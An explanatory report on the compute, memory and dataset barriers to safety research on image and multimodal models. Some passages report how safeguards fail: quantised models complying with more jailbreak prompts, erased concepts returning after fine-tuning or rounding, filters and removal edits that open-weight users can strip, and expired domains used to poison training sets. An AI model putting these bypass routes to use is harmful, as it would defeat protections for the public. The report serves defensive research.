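# Infrastructure barriers to empirical safety research on large image and multimodal models

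## Safety experiments on image models and the computers they need

Multimodal models are machine-learning systems that take in or produce more than one kind of data, such as images and text. People use them to make pictures from written descriptions, answer questions about photographs and search large image collections. Safety researchers test what these models produce, study how they work internally, retrain them and inspect their training data. Nearly all of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. It also requires storage, network capacity and, for some experiments, many millions of images. A group that lacks any of these may have to shrink its experiment or give it up.

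### Encoders, vision-language models and diffusion models

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* sorts multimodal models into three families: encoders such as CLIP, vision-language models that generate text, and text-to-image models, mainly diffusion models.

An image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that other programs can use. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is probably the best known. The usual design, the vision transformer, splits an image into square patches and handles each patch roughly as a language model handles a word, as Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Prisma*, their paper on a software toolkit for studying such encoders. One common version of CLIP uses about 50 patches per image. CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions. Training pushes the numbers for an image towards those for its own caption and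 away from those for other captions. A program can then check how well any phrase fits any image by comparing their lists of numbers, which makes CLIP useful for searching and filtering large collections.

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images as input. It usually contains an image encoder and a small network that converts the encoder's output into the form the language model uses for words.

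A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over many steps. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) divides a text-to-image diffusion model into three parts. A text encoder converts the prompt (the written description) into numbers. A denoising network uses those numbers to remove some of the noise at each step, working on a compressed version of the picture. An autoencoder then expands the result into a full image. The denoising network accounts for most of the computing because it runs at every step. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a common technique called classifier-free guidance, in which the network runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once without it. A picture that takes 30 steps can therefore need 60 passes through the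 network.

Some recent multimodal language models also generate images. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared five of them with two versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used series of image generators.

Researchers' access to a model matters as well as its design. An open-weight model's developers publish its parameters, the numbers set during training, so outsiders can download, run, inspect and modify the model. With a closed model, outsiders can usually only send inputs and collect outputs.

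### Why safety researchers study them

People with little skill can use image generators to produce violent, sexual and hateful pictures. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) argue that a malicious user needs only an open-weight language model to write the prompts and a consumer GPU to run the generator. Anyone who downloads a model can switch off a filter that its developer attached.

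Generators can also reproduce pictures from their training data, which is a problem if a picture is private or under copyright. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews the evidence, including early studies that found Stable Diffusion copies some training images directly. This happens partly because some images are repeated in the training set, but captions seem to matter about as much, since models that generate without text copy far less often.

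The danger with vision-language models often comes from the image, so testing only the text would miss it. *SafeRI* (2026), which proposes a defence for such models, uses a benchmark of images crafted to carry and amplify a harmful request. It also uses a benchmark of 1,960 question-image pairs, half safe and half unsafe, to check whether a model adapts its answer to what the image shows.

The training data is also a concern. LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion image-text pairs, went offline in December 2023 after the researcher David Thiel found child sexual abuse material in it (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*). Its developers removed the links to the material he had detected and released a new version in August 2024. Other researchers had found hateful content and misogynistic stereotypes in it. Giakoumoglou and colleagues note that Stable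 Diffusion 1.5, which is still widely used, was trained on a version from before the cleanup.

### Five kinds of experiment

**Testing outputs** means feeding a model many prompts and judging what it produces. Giakoumoglou and colleagues had a language model rewrite news captions as harmful prompts, ran them through five open generators with the external filters off, and asked people to judge 1,500 of the resulting images. The share judged harmful ranged from 34.5% for self-harm prompts to 89.2% for gore prompts. Some of the generators were community versions fine-tuned on explicit material, so the figures are better evidence of what a determined user can obtain than of what an ordinary user would see.

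Of the experiments in this section, only output tests also work on closed models. *FVH-Bench* (2026) covers 11 generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro.

Some researchers save a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and look for patterns that correspond to something a person would recognise. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations into features, on two image generators. They found that a single feature could help to identify nudity in the generated pictures. Both generators need only one denoising step, so researchers don't have to handle a separate set of activations for each of many steps.

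The results from the 150 autoencoders trained on the two models suggest why a single attempt can mislead. One autoencoder reproduced the activations almost perfectly but used only 1.5% of its features, which left very few to interpret. A group that trained only that one could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to the much larger generator Flux 1 and used the features they found to steer its images.

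**Fine-tuning or removing a capability.** Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of data. Researchers use it to remove a model's ability to produce something, then fine-tune again to test whether the removal lasts. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) removed Stable Diffusion 1.4's ability to generate golf balls and the style of Van Gogh. They found that further training on unrelated pictures could restore it, in the worst case after only 50 images.

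Their results are more mixed than that case implies. They tried four removal methods on each of two concepts. Of the eight combinations, the concept returned in three, stayed away in four, and had never really been removed in the last. The concepts, golf balls and Van Gogh, are also harmless stand-ins, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an old and small model. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *EraseAnything++* that removal methods from that generation do not transfer well to newer designs. They developed a method for Flux that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It is therefore unclear how far the findings on revival apply to current generators, and finding out requires running the experiment on a larger model.

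**Auditing a dataset** means examining the training data directly. Hong and colleagues searched CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, and found credit card numbers, passport numbers, and an estimated 136,000 or more images of résumés. They also estimated that the collection's face-blurring tool had missed at least 100 million real faces. CommonPool's curators distribute a table of web addresses and captions, so anyone who wants to see the images must first download them.

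**Training from scratch with changed data.** Fine-tuning cannot fully show what a model would have been like if certain images had never been in its training set. To find out, researchers train at least two models that differ only in their data. Creţu and colleagues trained models with and without pictures of children to test a proposed safeguard against the generation of child sexual abuse material. They used a child wearing glasses as a harmless proxy for that material. Their best filter caught about 94% of the pictures of children, but models trained on the remaining data could still produce the proxy concept after a few more attempts. They conclude that the safeguard gives closed models limited protection and open-weight models none.

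To keep the work affordable, Creţu and colleagues trained only the denoising network, on datasets of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images. Training the original Stable Diffusion 1 models took billions of images and hundreds of GPUs, a scale the researchers call infeasible for them. They argue that the smaller models were good enough because the test requires only recognisable pictures of children.

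### How an image reaches a GPU

A training image is stored as a compressed file, such as a JPEG. The file may be on a disk inside the computer, on a shared disk elsewhere in the building, or in object storage, which is a cloud service that holds files as separately addressed objects and bills by volume, request and transfer. The computer loads the file into its main memory, over a network if the file is not on its own disk. The CPU, the computer's ordinary processor, then decodes the image, resizes it and groups it with others into a batch.

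An image takes up more space once the processor has decoded it. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes up 786,432 bytes, while the JPEG is often a tenth of that or less. The batch then moves into the GPU's own memory, which is separate from the computer's main memory and, on most large machines, much smaller. The GPU can work at full speed only on data already in its own memory, which must also hold the model.

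When a researcher generates images or records activations, most of the data flows the other way, from GPU memory through main memory to storage. In both directions, the slowest stage limits the overall speed, so a slow disk can leave an expensive GPU idle.

Large experiments use several GPUs. A node is one server, commonly with four or eight GPUs, and the interconnect is the network that joins GPUs within a node or between nodes. Links between nodes are generally slower than the fast links within a node. This difference matters a lot for training, where GPUs constantly exchange results, but hardly at all for jobs such as labelling, where each GPU can process separate images independently.

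Researchers measure computing in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. Creţu and colleagues ran a labelling program on eight GPUs for nine days to find the pictures of children in their larger dataset. That comes to 1,728 GPU-hours (8 × 9 × 24) if the machines never stopped. A single GPU could have done the same work in 72 days. The measure does not account for differences between GPU models or show whether a job needs all its GPUs at once.

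Few groups own enough hardware for every experiment, so many rent machines in data centres run by cloud providers such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The researcher chooses a type of machine, which may be a whole node or part of one, connects to it over the internet, installs software and copies in the data. Providers generally charge from start-up to shut-down whether or not the GPUs are busy, so an hour of waiting for images costs as much as an hour of training. The machine's built-in disks may lose their contents when the rental ends, so researchers usually keep their data in object storage or on a separate rented disk, which they also pay for.

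The five kinds of experiment put pressure on different parts of this system.

| Kind of experiment | Resource it strains most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing outputs | GPU-hours, and people's time | Each image takes many passes through the model, and someone has to judge the results |
| Recording activations | Storage | The activations from one image can take up far more space than the image |
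| Fine-tuning or removing a capability | GPU memory | Training keeps extra numbers in memory alongside the parameters |
| Auditing a dataset | Network and storage | The researcher has to fetch the images before examining them |
| Training from scratch with changed data | GPU-hours on connected GPUs | The GPUs process the whole dataset, usually several times, for each version of the data |

These cases are typical, but a different method can make another resource the main constraint. Testing a closed model's outputs requires almost no hardware, because the developer runs the model and the researcher pays for each image. Removal methods also vary widely in the time and memory they need. The defence that Aladawi and colleagues propose takes about six minutes and 12 gigabytes of GPU memory, which a good consumer card can supply. They report that an earlier alternative takes about two hours and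 more than 40 gigabytes.

### The example project

The example project is a hypothetical piece of research by a three-person university group. It has three parts:

- (a) The group generates 50,000 images with a 12-billion-parameter open-weight diffusion model and records activations as the model runs.
- (b) The group fine-tunes the whole model to remove a class of harmful images, and then tests whether the ability to produce them returns.
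- (c) The group trains a small image encoder on 100 million image-text pairs, once with filtering and once without.

The project includes every kind of experiment except a full audit. Part (c) comes close to one, because the group has to examine all 100 million pairs before deciding which to drop.

Each part is ambitious for three people but close to published work. Flux, with 12 billion parameters, is a suitable model for (a) and (b). The 50,000 images in (a) are fewer than the 82,880 that *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* collected from seven models. Part (b) goes further than the removal studies above. Fan and colleagues worked on a model of this size but trained only small added weights, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 has roughly a tenth as many parameters. The dataset in (c) is about three times as large as the biggest one that Creţu and colleagues used, but less than 1% of the size of CommonPool.

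## What fits in GPU memory

A GPU's memory limits which models a researcher can run or train on it. Data-centre cards commonly have 80 gigabytes (GB), and some newer ones have 141 GB or more. The consumer cards in the studies below have 24 or 32 GB. A model that does not fit needs several GPUs or a workaround. Some workarounds only slow the work, while others alter the model and can change the answer to a safety question.

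### Running a model

To run a model, the GPU has to hold its parameters:

memory for parameters = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Researchers usually run image generators with 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. The 12-billion-parameter model in the example project therefore needs 24 GB.

Flux 1's two text encoders and its autoencoder need memory too. The larger encoder has nearly five billion parameters and takes up roughly 10 GB. The smaller one and the autoencoder together need less than half a gigabyte. That brings the total to about 34 GB, which fits easily on an 80 GB card but not on a 32 GB one.

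The group can reduce the memory it needs without affecting the experiment. The text encoders finish their work before the denoising starts, so the group can encode a batch of prompts, save the results and clear the encoders from memory. Each encoded prompt takes about 4 MB, so a thousand need about 4 GB of disk. The denoising network then fits on a 32 GB card with about 8 GB to spare. Generating a picture adds fairly little to memory use, because the GPU can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them.

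### Training a model

In each training step, the GPU runs the model forwards, measures the error and works backwards to find each parameter's gradient, which is how a small change in that parameter would affect the error. An optimiser then uses the gradients to update the parameters. Adam, the most common optimiser, keeps two running averages (the "moments") for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient.

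Training usually uses mixed precision, in which the GPU does most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers but keeps a 32-bit master copy of the parameters. The 32-bit copy is needed because a single step often changes a parameter so little that the change would be lost to rounding in 16 bits.

| What the GPU holds | Bytes per parameter | For 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 16-bit | 2 | 24 GB |
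| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 24 GB |
| Master copy, 32-bit | 4 | 48 GB |
| First moment, 32-bit | 4 | 48 GB |
| Second moment, 32-bit | 4 | 48 GB |
| Total | 16 | 192 GB |

Training the whole model therefore takes at least three 80 GB cards, before counting activations. The figure of 16 bytes per parameter depends on the software. Some programs keep gradients at 32 bits, which raises it to 18. A version of Adam that stores each moment in one byte lowers it to 10, or 120 GB for this model.

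Part (c) of the example project is much easier. A small CLIP-style model has about 150 million parameters, including its text encoder, so the same formula gives only 2.4 GB. The batch of images fills the memory instead. CLIP-style training benefits from large batches because it compares every image with every caption in the batch.

### Why images and video need more

During training, the GPU has to keep most activations until it has worked backwards through the model. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *BitSparse* that the memory for activations grows with the number of tokens (units such as parts of words or patches of an image) the model processes at once, while the memory for parameters, gradients and moments stays largely the same whatever the input.

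The number of image tokens grows with the square of the resolution. In Flux 1, each token covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a 512 by 512 image has 1,024 tokens, a 1,024 by 1,024 image has 4,096, and a 2,048 by 2,048 image has 16,384. Video multiplies the count by the number of frames, unless the model also compresses neighbouring frames together. Without that compression, sixteen 512 by 512 frames need as many tokens as one 2,048 by 2,048 image.

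Part (b) can be roughly estimated for Flux 1, which has 57 blocks of layers that each output 3,072 numbers per token. For one picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a block's output takes up about 25 megabytes (4,096 tokens × 3,072 numbers × 2 bytes). Each block also has to keep its intermediate results. If these come to about 15 times the size of the output, which is typical, one picture takes up more than 20 GB across all 57 blocks. Doubling the picture's width and height would push that beyond 80 GB.

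### Workarounds that cost time

**Activation recomputation** saves most of that memory. The GPU keeps only the output of each block, about 1.4 GB for the picture above, and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This adds a second forward pass to each step. The backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so each step takes roughly a third longer.

Compression can avoid even that delay in some models. Zhu and colleagues cut the memory per token by about 30% in two language models, with at most 1% extra running time at practical input lengths. Their method stores only the nonzero activations and recovers them exactly. However, it depends on a type of layer that outputs many zeros, and Flux uses a different type.

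**Model sharding** splits the parameters, gradients and optimiser data across several GPUs. Eight GPUs would each hold 24 GB of the 192 GB. The GPUs send one another the missing pieces of a layer before computing it and discard them afterwards. Because of this traffic, sharding works best within one node.

**Offloading** moves data to the computer's main memory. If the group offloads the master copy and both moments, 144 GB moves there and 48 GB stays on the GPU. After each step, the gradients go out and the updated parameters come back, a total of 48 GB. At 25 GB per second, a realistic speed for many machines, these transfers take about two seconds. The CPU also has to do the optimiser's arithmetic, and it is slower at this than a GPU.

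With both offloading and recomputation, a single 80 GB card can fine-tune all 12 billion parameters, provided the computer has well over 144 GB of main memory. Training would be slower, but these methods leave the model and training procedure unchanged, so they should not affect the experiment's findings apart from tiny rounding differences.

### Workarounds that change the model

**Low-rank fine-tuning**, often called LoRA, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. For example, a layer with a 3,072 by 3,072 grid of parameters has about 9.4 million of them. The researcher trains two smaller grids of 3,072 by 32, and the layer then uses the original grid plus their product. The two smaller grids contain about 197,000 parameters in total, or 2% of the original number.

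Only the added parameters need gradients, a master copy and moments. If they amount to 1% of a 12-billion-parameter model, they take up about 2 GB, and the total is about 26 GB. The method saves less time than memory, because every step still runs forwards and backwards through the full model. It also limits how training can change the model.

**Quantisation** stores each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a parameter can take only 16 values. Small groups of parameters also share a scaling factor. The main 4-bit format that Kaya (2026) tested in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* uses 4.5 bits per parameter, including the scaling factors. This shrinks the example model from 24 GB to less than 7 GB. The corresponding 8-bit format would need about 13 GB. The software often has to convert the numbers back to 16 bits before using them, which can slow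 the model down.

Researchers often combine the two methods by freezing a 4-bit model and training low-rank additions at higher precision.

| Way of fine-tuning 12 billion parameters | GPU memory before activations | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, sharded over eight GPUs | 24 GB on each | Heavy traffic between GPUs |
| Full fine-tuning with offloading | 48 GB | Transfers and slow CPU arithmetic at every update |
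| Low-rank, 16-bit model | About 26 GB | Limits on what training can change |
| Low-rank, 4-bit model | About 9 GB | The same limits, plus rounding errors in the original model |

In *Beyond Generative Decoding*, Wen and Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open-weight model that accepts text, images, audio and video, on one 32 GB consumer GPU. Ordinary training of seven billion parameters would need at least 112 GB. They used a 4-bit model, low-rank additions and activation recomputation. They processed one clip at a time, took no more than 16 frames from each, and capped the number of pixels per frame. Peak memory use was between 10 and 21 GB. The pixel cap saved the most memory, while the number of frames had more effect on accuracy.

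The task was to judge how positive or negative a speaker in a short video was, and the model did about as well as recent specialised systems. But the video may not have helped much, because on the smaller of two datasets, a version that received only the transcript made smaller errors than versions that also received video. The study is therefore good evidence that this kind of training fits on a consumer card, but weak evidence that low-resolution frames are good enough for safety research. If an attacker hides a harmful instruction in small lettering, a pixel cap could make it unreadable to the model, which would then look safer than it is.

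### Does a quantised model refuse the same requests?

Kaya compared three small text chat models with their quantised copies, and the effect of 4-bit quantisation varied by model. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) at full precision but 34.8% at 4 bits. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe on a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply and let the model continue. An automated judge rated 18.0% of its continuations harmful at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits. Kaya's own labels suggested a larger rise, though with a wide margin of error. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change on either test.

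The 4-bit copy of Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so its lower figure does not mean it had become better at recognising harm.

Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects by shuffling the rounding errors or replacing them with random noise. On average, the altered models behaved much like the originals, so the effect seems to depend on the exact errors a format introduces. Another popular 4-bit format shifted neither Llama nor Qwen2.5. A researcher therefore cannot predict the change from the number of bits and has to test each copy against the original. None of the 8-bit copies shifted significantly after Kaya corrected for the number of tests.

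There is less evidence on models that accept images. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 420 harmful inputs to LLaVA-v1.6-13B. The original coherently refused 39.0% of them and a 4-bit copy refused 33.9%, a difference of about 21 answers. This gap could partly be noise, because Kaya found that even 8-bit copies with no overall shift received a different label on 3% to 10% of prompts.

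Elluru and colleagues also examined the components of two smaller vision-language models after reducing their image-processing parts to 4 bits. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only two to three percentage points. The 25 most important components were mostly the same as before but in a different order, and the 25 least important were almost entirely different. For part (a) of the example project, this means that features the group finds in a 4-bit generator may not describe the 16-bit one, even if the pictures look equally good.

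### Does a removed capability stay removed?

Quantisation can have a larger effect when researchers have tried to make a model forget something. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that this is because removal methods often make tiny changes to many parameters, which rounding can erase.

Suppose a 4-bit format can store only multiples of 0.01. A parameter starts at 0.0312, and the removal method lowers it to 0.0305. Both numbers round to 0.03, so quantisation erases the change. The steps in an 8-bit format are about 16 times finer, so the two numbers would remain distinct.

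*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) measured parameter changes in Llama-3.2-1B under two common methods that update the whole model. Less than 1% of the changes were as large as half a 4-bit step. Some smaller changes will also survive rounding if the parameter was already close to a rounding boundary, but most will not.

Quantisation can partly reverse unlearning. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), text models trained to forget a set of news articles retained about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and about 54% after 4-bit quantisation. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier paper that reported recovery of up to 83%.

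Quantization affects other unlearning methods much less. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports a score of 24.4% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge at 16 bits, and 26.3% when the researchers applied the method to a 4-bit model. Both scores are close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The method in *KUDA* (2026) also showed no consistent recovery of the removed knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, although the 4-bit models lost some general ability.

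Evidence is mixed on whether changes made by low-rank fine-tuning survive rounding. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* recommends the method as a way to make larger changes that do. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) report a failure. They used a single 24 GB card to train low-rank additions to a 4-bit version of Llama-3-8B, to make it forget facts about fictional authors. Four methods brought accuracy on those facts below 4%, but it rose to between 5% and 26% when the researchers simulated rounding the additions to 4 bits too.

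That failure may be uncommon in practice, because the forgotten answers did not return when Khan and Sohel merged the additions into the model before rounding it. Their claim that 8-bit rounding is harmless is also doubtful. In their 8-bit test, accuracy was zero even for methods that had failed to remove the facts, yet the same models scored around 55% to 60% at 4 bits. This suggests the 8-bit test broke the models.

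A small group might therefore find more or less durability with low-rank fine-tuning than it would with full fine-tuning. Memorisation may also differ, because low-rank additions have far fewer parameters in which to store training images. Even if a low-rank model copies few of those images, a fully fine-tuned model might copy many.

### Evidence from image models

Most of these results come from text models. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to stop generating nudity. Standard prompts produced nudity less than 1% of the time at both 32 and 16 bits. The researchers did not test 8 or 4 bits, where the text models had problems.

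Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) did test those formats in *RAZOR*, but on CLIP rather than an image generator. In one dataset, recognition of images the model was meant to forget rose after quantisation from 42–48% to 54–59% for three methods that change much of the model, but by less than half a percentage point for two methods, including their own, that edit only selected layers.

In 13 of the 15 combinations of method and dataset, the 8-bit model's accuracy on other images equals the original accuracy divided by 1.01, to within a hundredth of a percentage point. Separate measurements would not normally produce such a regular pattern, so these figures need checking. Until someone repeats the experiment, they are weak evidence about how image models behave.

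The same paper reports that seven removal methods needed between 3.6 and 30.8 GB of memory on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Ranjan and colleagues' method used only 4.2 GB, partly because it edits the text encoder and not the denoising network. If the model is open-weight, however, a user could undo the removal by replacing the edited text encoder with the original, which is publicly available. Low-rank removal has a similar problem if the developer distributes the added parameters as a separate file, because the user can leave them out.

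For the example project, the safest choice is to run part (a) at 16 bits, which fits on a single 80 GB card. Part (b) should use full fine-tuning, either sharded over several GPUs or with offloading on one. After removing the harmful capability, the group should also test 8-bit and 4-bit copies of the model, since people who download it may well run it at those precisions. These copies need less memory than the original, so testing them requires no extra hardware.

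## Obtaining image datasets

Part (c) of the example project needs 100 million image-text pairs. Most public collections of that size, such as CommonPool, are tables of web addresses and captions, so each research group has to download the images itself.

### Why the collections contain only links

In 2022, LAION, a German non-profit that builds open datasets, released LAION-5B, a table with 5.85 billion rows. Each row gives an image's web address, caption, width and height, plus computed scores such as how well the caption fits the picture and how likely the picture is to be sexually explicit. The addresses come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the captions are the descriptions that websites attach to images for people who cannot see them. According to LAION's *FAQ*, the organisation downloaded the pictures to compute the scores and then discarded them.

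Size is one reason dataset creators share only links. In the datasheet for *LAION-5B*, its creators write that they cannot offer an archive of so many images or guarantee that the images will stay online. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) also cites privacy and copyright. LAION does not own the images, so its licence covers only the table of links.

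Researchers still release image datasets without the images. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) released new captions for about 490 million images, but not the images.

### From a list to pictures

The usual tool for the download is img2dataset, a free program by Romain Beaumont. It works through the list in blocks of 10,000 addresses, with many downloads running at once:

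1. It fetches each file and computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one byte of the file changes.
2. It shrinks the picture, by default to 256 by 256 pixels with white borders, and saves it as a JPEG.
3. It packs the pictures and captions from each block into a dataset shard, one large file that a computer can read from start to finish. Separate files work for up to about a million images, after which ordinary file systems slow down badly.
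4. It records whether each download succeeded and, if not, the error message.

If the job breaks off, the program can resume with the missing shards.

Downloading the images doesn't require a GPU. The documentation for img2dataset gives a speed of about 1,350 images per second on one machine, or 100 million in 20 hours. That speed requires a network connection of roughly one gigabit per second and up to 16 processor cores. It may also require a special server for looking up domain names, because a large list of image links contains millions of domains. The datasheet's estimate for all of LAION-5B is seven days on ten nodes.

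These are good conditions, and many researchers get worse results. Carlini and colleagues monitored requests for images from a list of 12 million. Some users finished downloading in a few hours, while others took several weeks.

Some failed downloads are easy to miss. *Theia* (2026), which describes rebuilding a link-only collection of incident photographs, warns that an error page can be saved under an image's file name. With its default settings, img2dataset has to open each image to resize it, so it should catch most of these pages.

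### How much space 100 million images need

In *How many disk space will be consumed if downloading all images?*, an online discussion started by the user eeyrw, a LAION member recalled that the full LAION-5B download took up about 240 terabytes (TB). The member believed that the shorter side of each picture was at most 384 pixels. This gives:

240 TB ÷ 5.85 billion ≈ 41 kilobytes (KB) per image

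41 KB × 100 million ≈ 4 TB

The img2dataset documentation also gives 240 TB, though it may describe the same download. The true size per picture is probably a little higher, because the 5.85 billion links include some that failed. If a tenth of the links failed, each saved picture averaged about 46 KB, and the project would need 4.6 TB.

Resolution makes a bigger difference. The documentation gives about 30 KB per image at 256 by 256 pixels, or 3 TB for the project. That resolution is enough for a small encoder, which typically takes images of 224 by 224. Keeping the original files would take 10 to 13 TB.

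A single large hard disk can hold 4 TB, so storage capacity alone would not stop the group. Keeping the data in the cloud adds monthly and transfer charges. The LAION member advised first downloading two to five million images to measure the average image size and the download success rate.

### Link rot

Link rot is the gradual loss of web content as site owners delete pages, move files or give up their domain names. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that LAION-5B had lost about 10% of its images this way. Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that 12% of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a list from 2018, had gone offline.

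More recent downloads of CommonPool lost about twice as much. In April 2025, Hong and colleagues could not fetch 21.4% of their 12.8 million links. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, obtained 98.3 million images from 128 million links, a loss of 23%. Oh and colleagues used a list by the project that made CommonPool, and lost 24% of the 372 million links they had tried by April 2026.

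Not all of these failures are link rot. In the download by Oh and colleagues, servers refused access for 6.5% of links, which can mean that a website blocks bulk downloading but still shows the image to ordinary visitors. By default, img2dataset also times out after ten seconds per image, does not retry, and skips images whose websites mark them as off limits to AI. A group with a slow connection can therefore get fewer images than a group with a faster one, even from the same list on the same day.

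Quality rules can remove even more. Oh and colleagues rejected pictures with a side shorter than 256 pixels, and only about 40% of the links they tried gave them a usable image. At that rate, the example project would have to try about 250 million links to get 100 million pictures, compared with about 130 million without a size rule. CommonPool's table includes image sizes, so a researcher can drop most of the small pictures before downloading any images.

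### Same list, different data

Link rot does little harm to the comparison in part (c), because the group downloads the images once and makes the filtered and unfiltered versions from the same copy, so both versions lack the same pictures. Link rot becomes a problem when another group tries to repeat the experiment from the list a year or two later.

Dead links can bias a safety study because people have reasons to take down pictures that are illegal, private or under copyright, and safety researchers often study those pictures. For example, a filter for violent images would appear to achieve less if websites had already deleted many such images. Losing a fifth of the pictures at random would probably not change the result much.

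Replacing the lost images does not solve this. The download program in *Theia* takes a new link from the list whenever one fails, until it has exactly 100,000 images. Two groups that did this would have datasets of the same size but with different images.

Memorisation studies depend even more on the exact images, because the researcher has to know what the model saw in training. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* tests whether an outsider can tell if a picture was in Stable Diffusion's training data. The researchers could not be certain that every picture in their "training" group had been used in training. They argue that wrongly included pictures only make the task harder, so the success rates are, if anything, too low. An underestimate is acceptable in a study that shows a leak, but it is a problem for one that finds no leak and concludes that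 the model is safe.

Researchers can reduce the damage by publishing the address and hash of every image they used, which img2dataset already records. Another group can then measure how much of the same data it has, even if copyright prevents the first group from distributing the images.

### Changed pictures behind old addresses

A working link may lead to a different picture from the one its caption describes. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions with one from 2023. Of the 3.3 million original files, 1.1 million were identical and 1.8 million had changed.

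Many of these changes are harmless, such as when a website recompresses its images. But domain names also change hands, and the new owner can serve a different image while the caption in the list stays the same. Someone could use this to slip misleading or harmful images into training data. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of such tampering in two large lists and found none.

Hashes protect against this, since the program can discard any file that does not match the original. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six lists added hashes, including the three that make up LAION-5B. However, in Conceptual Captions, checking hashes would discard 62% of the pictures still online, most of them probably harmless. A looser comparison that tolerates small edits would keep more pictures but would be easier for an attacker to get past.

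### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a Stanford Internet Observatory report, led LAION to take LAION-5B offline in December 2023. Thiel identified 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse material. That is about one link in six million, so a random sample of 100 million links would have included about 17. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had such material, unless they had taken "extraordinary measures" to prevent it. LAION urged anyone with a copy to delete or clean it.

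*Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) describes how LAION cleaned the list without opening the suspect links. In early 2023, LAION had computed hashes of the original images to guard against tampering. It compared these with about 16 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, two organisations that catalogue known abuse material, and with a further list from Thiel. LAION removed the 2,236 links that matched and released Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs, on 30 August 2024.

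LAION's upper bound of 2,236 applies only to material that these organisations had already catalogued. Exact hashes also miss known pictures that a website has resized or recompressed.

LAION believes that about 1,228 of the 2,236 links were already dead, because Thiel had found only 1,008 that worked. That would mean 55% of these links were dead, compared with about 10% of LAION-5B links in general. The estimate is rough, but it supports the suspicion that harmful images disappear faster than others.

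### What changed for auditors

Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in most countries, and many have no clear exemption for researchers. An auditor who downloads the images on a large, unchecked list therefore takes a legal risk, even if they do so to find and report such material.

The safest check is to compare image hashes with lists from child-protection organisations before anyone looks at the pictures. LAION recommends that research groups obtain these lists, which requires an agreement with each organisation. LAION already had an agreement with the Internet Watch Foundation, but a three-person university group would probably have none in place.

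Anyone with an old copy of LAION-5B can remove illegal links by comparing it with Re-LAION-5B and deleting every entry missing from the newer list. The deleted entries include tens of millions of ordinary image-text pairs, so the comparison does not reveal which links were illegal.

Those additional deletions make Re-LAION-5B a poor substitute for the original in an audit. LAION also removed about 65 million pairs that had both a very high score for explicit content and suspicious words in the caption. A stricter version omits 176 million pairs, but that still accounts for only about half of the difference of roughly 320 million between the old and new totals. An auditor who wants to know what Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on now has to work from a list that lacks many of the pairs most likely to matter.

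Auditors have also lost LAION's search index, which found pictures by their content and let researchers locate a rare subject without downloading the whole dataset. Hong and colleagues note that the search website is no longer accessible, although its code still is. An auditor may need to search billions of images without training a model. In the discussion about disk space, a LAION member remarked that anyone who can afford to train on two billion images can afford to store them, which is true of model developers but not necessarily of auditors.

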